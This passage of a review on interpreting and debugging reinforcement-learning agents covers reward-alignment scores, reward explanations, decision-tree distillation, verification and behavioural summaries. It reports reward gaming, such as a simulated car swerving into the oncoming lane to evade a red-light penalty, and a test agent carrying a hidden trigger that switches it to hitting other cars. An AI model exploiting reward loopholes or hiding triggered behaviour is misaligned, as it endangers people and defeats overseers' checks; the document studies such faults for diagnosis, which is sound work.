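However, the score depends on which trajectories the person ranks. Suppose the designer of the car at the red light ranks only braking and driving through on red, with braking first. Braking also earns more reward, so the reward function scores 1. If the designer adds the route through the oncoming lane and ranks it second, the score falls to 0.33, because that route earns the most reward. A designer who had never thought of that route would see a perfect score. To make such omissions less likely, Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting trajectories from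 partly trained agents with different reward functions, because these agents behave differently.

### Choosing and tuning rewards with the score

The 2025 study tested the score on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. They used a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent must avoid hunger for as much of the time as possible. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw 12 trajectories with videos, ranked by an expert's preference, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. The better function was the one that produced better agents in separate training runs.

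| Information about the reward functions | Better one chosen | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The functions alone | 65% | 3.19 |
| Functions and score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Functions, score and a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Six of the 11 participants did no better than chance (50%) when they saw only the reward functions. One pair of functions shows why the task was hard. The first used the values 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the second used −0.05, 0.2, 1 and 1. Agents trained on the first avoided hunger for about 50 of the 200 steps, while agents trained on the second avoided it for fewer than two.

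Two participants least liked the version with the score but no chart, because they found that a single number lacked detail. The chart showed which trajectories the reward function had put in the wrong place, and one participant said this gave a better idea of what behaviour the function favoured. Yet the chart barely improved people's choices, since choosing between two finished functions doesn't require knowing what is wrong with either. Someone who had to repair one would probably need the chart more.

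The improvement from 65% to 93% overstates what the score would do in practice. The researchers ordered the trajectories by how long the agent had avoided hunger, instead of asking a human expert to rank them, and used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The score therefore contained information about the right answer, and a real expert's preferences would be less consistent. The choices were also fairly clear-cut, because in 11 of the 12 pairs the worse function produced agents that were hungry almost all the time. People chose faster with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times left out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

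In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander. This time one of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in each pair of videos. All the participants could see how much reward their weights gave to each video, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five people's weights.

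The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show how large the benefit is. The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, and one person with a perfect reward function and four with useless ones would produce the same figures. One more success in that group would have doubled its average. Tuning was laborious even with the score. People who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. An algorithm that adjusted the weights to improve the score produced agents that landed on the pad in 70% of tests. This was not significantly different from the result for people who had the score, so a person may not need to do the tuning.

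More complex tasks may need many more preferences. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories, which form 66 pairs, had a correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the score to screen reward functions for a realistic racing game. An AI model provided the preferences by comparing agents using videos and driving data. The score did not predict the model's choices comfortably better than chance until it was based on about 100 preferences. The main experiments had collected at most 40, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the screening had probably not helped much.

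Both user studies also gave people the right reward components and asked them only to choose suitable numbers. In Tartu, by contrast, no weight on the red-light penalty would have closed the loophole. The 2026 paper leaves identifying which part of a reward function is at fault to future work.

### How much of a reward function people can take in

To find the faulty part, a person has to know what the reward function contains. Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of conveying this in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When the reward function had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Telling them the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but complete or nearly complete information was also associated with a higher workload.

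Abstractions, which replace the details with a simpler description, were the next most effective approach. When the reward function was complex, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports further experiments in which people did several tasks at once or worked with several agents. These showed a similar trade-off between complete information and workload, and the abstractions had to suit the task and the user.

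An abstraction can also hide faults from someone looking for them, and tests of understanding may not detect this. A designer could summarise Tartu's eight reward terms as "make progress, avoid collisions, obey traffic lights and drive smoothly". This is much easier to remember than the full list, but it hides that the red-light penalty covers only one lane. An abstraction made by the person who wrote the reward function is especially likely to describe what that person meant. Someone checking the reward function could use the abstraction to decide where to look, but would then need the exact definition.

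Sanneman also analysed four measures of how closely a person's idea of the reward matches the agent's. The measures reflected two separate things: whether the person has the right features and weights, and whether the person and the agent would behave the same way. Someone might know that the car loses 8 points for crossing the line without realising that it will therefore use the oncoming lane. A person can find a wrong weight by reading the reward function accurately, but to find a loophole they must also work out what behaviour the function encourages.

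### Telling a teacher what the robot has not learned

A robot that learns its reward from demonstrations can have faults in that reward that nobody wrote into it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people could teach such a robot more efficiently if they could see the gaps in what it has learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a version of this idea.

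In their example, a person repeatedly guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup's distance from a laptop on the table varies. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. If it assumes the person doesn't care, it will later carry coffee too close to the laptop.

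Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations:

σ_i² = Σ_j (φ_i(τ_j) − φ̄_i)² / (n − 1)

φ_i(τ_j) is the value of feature i in demonstration j, φ̄_i is its average and n is the number of demonstrations. If the cup tilts by between 1 and 3 degrees every time, the person was probably controlling the tilt. If its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, they probably weren't controlling the distance.

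Degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, so the system has to estimate how much variation is normal for each feature. It runs simulations in which the demonstrator either controls the feature or ignores it, and records the variance in both cases. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best accounts for the real demonstrations. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork. High variance can mean either that the person neglected a feature or that they don't care about it, so the system tells them which feature is uncertain and asks for more demonstrations.

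The user study had 12 participants and a real robot arm. The participants knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task with its current reward function, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed earlier set and measured how much the learned reward improved.

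| Guidance before the demonstrations | Average change in the learned reward's performance |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Naming the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

A change of 1 would cover the whole range from the worst test trajectory to the best, so these effects are small. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant, but it came mostly from how the system used the demonstrations. When the robot had named the laptop, the system relied on the new demonstrations to learn about the laptop and on the old ones for everything else. Without this weighting, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

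Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named a feature, because otherwise there is no way to tell what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, and people's own accounts support it. Those who heard the feature's name overwhelmingly said they had emphasised it, while those who had watched the robot could tell that something was wrong but often picked the wrong feature.

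Hearing the right feature named did not always lead people to the right correction. When people heard that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and others moved the mug as far away as they could. The workload was about the same in all three conditions. Five people preferred hearing the feature's name, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

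The researchers arranged in advance for the robot to name the correct feature every time. The study therefore shows how a correct diagnosis can help a teacher, but not how often the system would make one from people's demonstrations. In simulations, where the researchers knew which features the demonstrator had neglected, the method generally worked better than asking about features at random. A wrong diagnosis could do harm, because the system would discount demonstrations of a feature the person had controlled carefully.

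### Using value decomposition while designing an agent

The alignment score and the robot's question both concern the reward function. Value decomposition can also expose faults in training, because it shows how much of each reward the agent expects. MacGlashan and colleagues used it in this way, and added a measure of how strongly each reward component influences the agent's choice:

I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖

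Q_¬i is the total Q-value without component i. The gradient ∇_a shows how to adjust the action to increase the value fastest, and λ is the size of the adjustment. A component has a large influence if removing it would push the agent towards a different action. A component with a large value may have no influence if the agent expects the same amount of it from every action.

The researchers used these tools on Lunar Lander and on a simulated two-legged robot that must walk over obstacles:

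| What they noticed | Likely cause | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After touchdown, the expected landing reward stayed flat and did not match what followed | The simulator paid the reward after a delay, and the agent could not tell how long it had waited | Add the time since the craft stopped moving to the agent's inputs | More accurate predictions |
| The expected crash penalty was sometimes positive | Errors in the value estimates | Force the estimate to stay negative | Clearer predictions but no better landings |
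| Early in training, the robot stood still | The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward | Start the penalty at 1% of its weight and raise it gradually | More forward progress and faster learning |

The three cases had different causes, and someone who looked only at the total reward could easily have confused them. For instance, a designer who saw the robot standing still might have concluded that the reward for walking was too low. The component estimates suggested instead that the final weights were acceptable but the penalty was too strong at the start, when the robot fell almost every time it moved.

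The designer can detect the first fault with little interpretation, by comparing the reward the agent expected with the reward it received for each component and looking for a mismatch. Finding the cause still took an expert who was willing to examine how the simulator worked.

MacGlashan and colleagues found and fixed these faults themselves, in standard test environments. Their agents eventually learned good policies there even without the changes. They present the cases as illustrations and did not compare designers who had the tools with designers who didn't. The cases show that the method can lead an expert from a symptom to a useful change, but not how much time it would save or how often it would point to the wrong cause.

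### When the reward is right and the agent is wrong

An alignment score doesn't measure whether an agent has learned the intended goal, because the score doesn't involve the agent. In CoinRun, the reward for reaching the coin could score perfectly even though the trained agent ran past the coin.

Value estimates are closer than the reward function to what the agent learned, and they sometimes expose a fault that the reward function doesn't contain. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the participants who spotted the exaggerated fear of harming allies used reward bars to do so. But comparing expected and actual rewards would not have revealed the CoinRun agent's fault in the training levels, where running to the end always earned the coin. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates are less closely linked to decisions in agents that learn their policy directly from the rewards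 they collect.

Some faults may be easier to repair in the policy than in the reward. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes a system that answers questions about why an agent playing a Mario game chose one action over another, and lets people correct the agent's behaviour. Participants took an average of 25 minutes to fix three faults, and only one person failed to fix one of them. The researchers then tried to remove the same faults by changing the reward and training eight new agents, which took between three and seven hours each. Six agents lost the same two faults and two lost none, so one fault survived in all eight. That fault may not have come from the reward function, or the researchers may not have found the right change. Even after the retraining, they did not know what had caused the faults, though participants had been able to fix them.

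In these tests the researchers told people which faults to fix. Finding an unknown fault is harder, and the evidence that explanations help comes mainly from methods that don't show rewards. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people were significantly better at picking out a flawed agent when they saw altered scenes in which the agent would act differently. *ACTER* (2024) found that explaining how other actions could have prevented a car crash did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure. That task required people to follow a longer chain of events.

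A fault can also stay hidden until a particular situation arises. For a debugging study, *ASQ-IT* (2023) combined two driving policies into one agent. The agent drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane below another car, and then switched to the second policy, which in one version tried to hit other cars. Someone who checked the normal driver's reward function would find nothing wrong, and reward bars from ordinary driving might look normal too. The 13 participants, who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning, looked for the fault in clips of the agent's behaviour.

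## Policies written in readable form compared with opaque policies

If the driving agent with the hidden trigger were a small decision tree, the trigger would be one of the tests in the tree, and a person reading the tree would come across it. The same goes for the car at the red light, whose policy near a junction might look like this:

- If the light is green, drive on.
- If the light is red and the oncoming lane is empty, swing into that lane.
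- Otherwise, brake.

Even someone who knows nothing about the reward function can spot the loophole by reading the second line. The rules don't show why the car swings out, but a person who only has to decide whether to let it on the road may not need to know.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should base high-stakes decisions on models they can read, instead of explaining models they can't. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and the people relying on it don't know when.

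An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

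The second part of the argument is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences are about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict electrical faults in New York, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which helped them find errors in their data.

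Rudin makes this claim for structured data with meaningful features, and accepts that readable models take more computing and expert time to build. One proposal in the paper would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how well readable models do at the same task.

These examples all involve single predictions, but when a tree imitates a policy, its errors accumulate. Suppose a tree agrees with a driving network on 98% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent. The chance that they never disagree over 200 decisions, or 20 seconds of driving for the Tartu policies, is 0.98²⁰⁰, which is less than 2%. After the first disagreement, the tree and the network may be in different places and face different choices. The agreement rate therefore overstates how well a tree that only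 explains the network predicts a whole journey. This problem does not arise if the tree replaces the network.

The objection to imitations also applies to CrystalBox's separate forecaster, but not to a drQ agent's reward bars, which come from the values the agent uses to choose its actions.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

Whether readable policies perform as well as opaque ones depends on how well engineers can train them, and decision trees are hard to train directly by trial and error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an existing method of this kind on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. After 200,000 practice runs, it scored 104 of a possible 200 points. Their method, VIPER, first trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it. VIPER's tree scored all 200 points with a single test and two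 leaves, the end points that give the action.

VIPER works as follows:

1. The trained network plays the game, and the system records each state and the action the network chose.
2. The system draws a training set from these examples, favouring states where a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The tree plays. In every state it reaches, the system records what the network would have done there, and adds this to the examples.
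4. The system repeats the second and third steps many times (80 rounds for the video game Pong) and keeps the tree that performs best.

The third step comes from an older method called DAgger. A tree that makes a small mistake may reach a state that the network never visited, so it needs examples of how to recover. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that trees and other simple policies perform worse when they learn only from states the network visited.

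The weighting in the second step is VIPER's own addition:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the reward the network can expect from state s, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action there. For the car at the red light, V is 8.1 and the worst action, driving through, is worth 1, so the weight is 7.1. On an open road, the best action might be worth 8.1 and the worst 8.0, for a weight of 0.1. An example from the red light would be 71 times as likely to enter the training set as one from the open road. The weight is cautious because it is based on the worst mistake the tree could make.

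Costs matter more than the number of mistakes because of how the tree loses reward. Without discounting, its total loss compared with the network is the sum of the costs of its own choices:

reward lost = E[Σ (V(s) − Q(s, tree's action))]

Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. The largest prize is through a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A policy that always goes left earns nothing, although it agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, while one that always goes right earns nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

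Some networks, like the Tartu policies, have no Q-values for the actions they don't choose. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, so an action the network almost never takes gets a very low value.

VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree (counting tests and leaves) that played Pong perfectly, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the picture. DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Even VIPER's trees are larger than necessary for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

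### What readable policies lose, and how large they are

More recent results range from a decision tree that earns more reward than its network to one that loses more than half the reward. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to networks for ten standard tasks. The trees usually came close to the networks on simple control problems but did much worse on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

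| Task | Study | Size of tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| HalfCheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Lunar Lander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

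The percentage of reward a tree loses relative to its network can be misleading about how well the tree performs. On HalfCheetah, the 2026 tree earned 44% less reward than the network it imitated, while the 2018 tree earned only 4% less. But if scores on the two versions of the task are comparable, the 2026 tree performed better, because it imitated a much better network.

In Lunar Lander, the tree outscored the network it had imitated. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had fitted its training too closely and that the simpler policy generalised better. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree also earned 23% more reward than the network it had imitated and kept the simulated grid running for longer, although it briefly overloaded a power line in one scenario.

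Each rule in a tree with 1,024 leaves can be read, but the whole tree is too long to take in, so Ringer and Tokic also tried to shorten theirs. Their method removes the branches that the tree uses least and undoes any cut that lowers the reward too far. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78%. Trees with about 120 leaves earned only 52% to 62%, but rewards varied so much between landings that these lower results may be due to chance.

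Cutting rarely used branches can make a policy unsafe. A branch that brakes for a child in the road would remain only if a child ran into the road during the tests.

Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering about 40,000 small policies that were trees, linear formulas or tiny networks. No form gave the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. A tree was best for Pong and a small network for Lunar Lander. None of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs compared with Pong's 20. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be, so the Tartu driving task, which has hundreds, may be hard to solve with a simple policy.

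The study measured a policy's simplicity in two ways: how long a computer takes to choose an action, and how long the policy is when written as a plain program. Decision trees did well on computing time because each decision follows a single path, but a tiny neural network could be a shorter program than a tree. "Readable" may therefore mean that a person can follow one decision or that they can understand the whole policy, and a large tree is readable only in the first sense.

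*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) argues for short formulas over decision trees, because even a tree with five splits makes people trace one path after another. Under one of its formulas, a simulated grazing creature moves towards the most grass if the amount there exceeds a number representing the creature's age. Small trees may be enough for some practical tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), as the trees grew from 3 to 31 tests, their reward came closer to the network's.

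The inputs also have to mean something to the reader, and choosing them takes expert work. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) fitted decision trees to networks that steer a team of simulated drones. The trees matched 78.2% of the networks' choices when given the drones' raw observations, and 97.9% when given 50 features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Each tree still had about 1,800 leaves, so the paper suggests that auditors read only the parts leading to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

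### Working with a readable teammate

The policies that researchers have shown to people are far smaller than this. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, created a teammate for the video game Minecraft that gathers materials while a person builds a house. They wrote its two decision trees by hand, with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other chose the teammate's action.

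In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game with three displays and answered questions every two minutes. One display had no explanation, one had a short phrase giving the trees' current output, and one showed the full trees with the active path highlighted.

| What the questions tested | Short phrase | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is happening now | No significant benefit | No significant benefit |
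| Understanding how the teammate decides | Better than no explanation | Better than no explanation |
| Predicting what it will do | No significant benefit | Better than no explanation |

In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people as they built the house with the teammate. They classed 17 as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the full trees didn't help them. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower with both trees on the screen than with one.

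This is probably because reading takes attention away from building, and skilled players could already guess what a helpful teammate would do. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after seeing the building times, so the difference between novices and experts needs to be replicated. People still rated the teammate with visible trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations, although both had the same policy.

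That study compared ways of showing one policy. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, compared readable policies with an opaque one in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They gave each of 50 people one of five teammates:

- a tree that the person could edit after each round
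- a tree that retrained itself for five minutes after each round and then showed the result
- a fixed tree that the person could see
- the same fixed tree, hidden
- a neural network.

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first, a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other, and people's best scores were significantly higher with the network than with any of the trees. In the second, players could work alone or cooperate. There, people did better with the network than with any tree except the editable one, and those who could edit their tree did better than those with a fixed one. Seeing the fixed tree gave no measurable advantage over having it hidden.

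The network was also a better player to begin with. With simulated partners, it scored 403 to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second. Paleja and colleagues conclude that opaque teammates are easier to train. However, the network had practised with a wide range of partners, while the trees had trained differently, so the gap is not due only to readability.

The researchers had to train large trees to get ones that worked, and then removed branches that could never apply or that repeated earlier tests. The final trees had two and three leaves. A policy with two leaves is easy to read, but it can distinguish only two kinds of situation.

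Editing made up for some of this. In the first kitchen, several people with editable trees beat the best score anyone achieved with the network in the third and fourth rounds. In the second, people who already knew about decision trees improved more than others. Opinions of the editing tool ranged from good to poor.

In the second kitchen, two simulated players following a hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients earned 408 points, far more than any of the teams. Writing a policy by hand may therefore beat both kinds of training when engineers understand the task well.

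### Following a decision and checking a whole policy

One way to shorten a large tree is to describe only how the policy differs from one the reader already knows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this in a maze. People first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who goes up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a tree to predict another agent's moves. Some trees were complete, while others had leaves labelled "same as Alice".

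When both trees had 9 or 10 leaves, people answered faster from complete trees than from trees that referred to a known policy. When both had 4 or 5 leaves, the difference in speed could have been due to chance, but people found the complete trees easier. The complete tree was both faster and easier to use when it was the smaller one, and neither kind had a clear advantage when it was the larger. Referring to a known policy therefore saved no effort, even though 98% of people remembered Alice's policy when asked. It might still help with trees too large to fit on a screen, which the study did not include.

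Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of tree. With complete trees, people predicted correctly 83% to 90% of the time, so they still made mistakes when the tree gave them the answer. The study had already excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions.

To predict one move, a reader follows one path through a tree. Approving an agent is harder, because the reader has to consider every situation it might meet. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something closer to approval, with 62 people and a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants received rules for a team's plans in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as always avoiding an opponent or reaching the flag by a certain time. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some plan could obey them and lose, or whether no plan could obey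 them.

On average, people were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Half of the sets of rules were valid, so approving every set would have scored about 50%. People leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, which a safety check is meant to catch.

Scores did not differ significantly whether people saw the rules as a formula, indented English or a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. The 13 people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher but were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described such logic as readable or made similar claims, and found that none had tested this on people.

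These rules limited an agent's plans but were not a policy. They allowed many plans, whereas a decision tree usually fixes one action for each situation, so a tree may be easier to check. But even a fixed policy can lead to many different journeys, depending on traffic and chance.

### Training, better displays and automatic checks

One reply to these results is that the participants had little practice. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which years of experience with formal methods best predicted correct answers, and they suggest training people to look for violations, as auditors do. Such training would have to reduce overconfidence as well as improve skill.

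Better displays could help too. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to the rules, and asking people which of several sets of rules is valid rather than whether a single set is. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) removes the need to write formulas. A person labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, which still requires them to recognise an unacceptable run. The system then discards every formula that conflicts with a label, even when it starts with millions of formulas.

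The most convincing reply is to have a computer check the policy. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree with 31 nodes to a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A checking program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and missed the ball. The researchers located the part of the tree responsible, added one node with a safer action, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The checks took less than five seconds. The program searched all the possible games, and people only had to understand one small part of the tree.

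The original network did not lose from that position, so the imitation had introduced the fault. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. Programs can also check networks, but the time needed grows quickly with the network's size.

A proof about a tree may not hold for the network it imitates. Farooq and Iqbal checked their drone trees and calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision in an episode of 200 steps. For the network, the strict upper limit adds the chance of a disagreement at every step:

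0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. The researchers instead ran the network in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. That is reassuring, but they could have collected the same evidence without a tree.

Someone also has to choose what to check. A program could prove that the car in the driving example never crosses the stop line on red, but the car would still drive around the line in the oncoming lane. According to Kohler and colleagues, designing checks that cover every risk is an open problem.

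### When readability is worth its cost

The case for a readable policy is strongest when the tree itself runs the system, has a few meaningful inputs and performs about as well as the network. Heat pumps and power grids look like promising candidates. Developers who already have a trained network can test whether a tree performs as well by fitting trees of several sizes to the network and running them all. Rudin's weaker proposal would in effect require this test, and it is a sensible rule for policies because it doesn't assume how much performance, if any, a readable policy loses.

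The results on Seaquest and the running robots suggest that a tree small enough to read would drive much worse in traffic than a network. A readable driving policy that crashes more often is worth having only if reading it lets engineers fix what causes the extra crashes. The Overcooked study found that editing a tree can improve it, but did not find that editing reliably makes it perform as well as a network.

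The reader's circumstances also matter. An auditor can spend a week studying a tree before anyone uses the system, but the Minecraft results suggest that an operator in the middle of a task may do better with a short phrase or no explanation.

Engineers can also keep the network and write only its limits in readable form. Farooq and Iqbal recommend monitoring a system while it runs as well as checking it beforehand, and they cite shielding, an existing technique that enforces safety rules during operation. For the car, a rule against entering the oncoming lane at a red light would be enough. But someone would have to think of that rule first, and the people who drew the stop line across only one lane had not thought of it.

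## Judging an agent by its behaviour alone

Anyone who watched the car at a red light with an empty oncoming lane would see the fault, without reading its rules or knowing its rewards. The Tartu team found the same fault by watching recordings of its own policy. Black-box alternatives rely on this kind of evidence, such as video clips, test results and accident records.

### The case for leaving the network closed

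Behavioural tests work on any trained agent. An auditor with only outside access usually can't use reward decomposition or VIPER, but can still put the agent in a situation and record what it does.

Testing takes time and money, but it doesn't make the agent perform worse. The developer doesn't have to retrain the network or replace it with a decision tree that earns less reward.

Explanations can also misstate an agent's reasons, which a recording can't do because it gives none. For example, HRA's Q-values included gold that the agent would never collect, and the sentence "I fear falling down the stairs" came from a predictor that measured only how close the stairs were. A clip of a crash may not be typical of the agent's behaviour, but the crash did happen. For someone deciding whether to allow a car on the road, how often it crashes matters more than why it prefers one lane to another.

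### Reliance without explanation

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on things that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Some plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

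Some writers on medical AI conclude that accuracy should come before explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) report in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that some have called putting interpretability first a "lethal prejudice". This argument justifies relying on a system only for tasks it was tested on, just as a drug trial for one illness does not show that the drug works for another.

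Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want to interpret an algorithm in order to do something else, such as justify its decisions or prevent discrimination, and that there may be other ways to do it. For example, an auditor could test for discrimination by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Krishnan also doubts that knowing how a network produced an answer would justify the answer, and compares this to a person who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper). This objection has less force against reward explanations, which describe what the agent stands to gain rather than how signals pass through its network.

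Duran (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that belief in an algorithm's output can be justified by factors outside the algorithm, without an account of its inner workings. Whether this is enough for trust is disputed. Baron holds that good inductive evidence can make it appropriate to trust an unexplainable system, while Fan holds that opacity rules out such trust. Robertson (2025), who discusses both views in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

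Several critics focus on the people who have to rely on the evidence. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), ordinary people affected by a decision can't reasonably be expected to check a model's reliability themselves, so developers and the authorities that use the model must demonstrate it. Even a reliable model may be unfair. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that how reliable a system must be depends on who is using it and what is ethically at stake.

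Other critics point to how people work with a system. Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. These points apply to a traffic-signal agent whose operator must decide when to overrule it, but hardly to an agent that works alone.

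Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity can make it harder to ensure that a system will work beyond the cases on which people tested it. Drug trials have the same weakness, since patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial.

### Choosing which behaviour to show

A person can watch only a small part of what an agent does, so the choice of clips matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments when a wrong action would cost the agent most:

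I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This is essentially the weight VIPER gives a state, so the red light again counts for far more than an open road. In Amir and Amir's tests, the system played 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so one kind of danger is less likely to fill all five clips.

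Amir and Amir summarised three agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They showed 40 people the summaries in pairs and asked which agent each person would want to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people often called it reckless.

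In a second study of 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was better than the basic version for comparing the two weakest agents, but made no significant difference in the other comparisons. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy in either study. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

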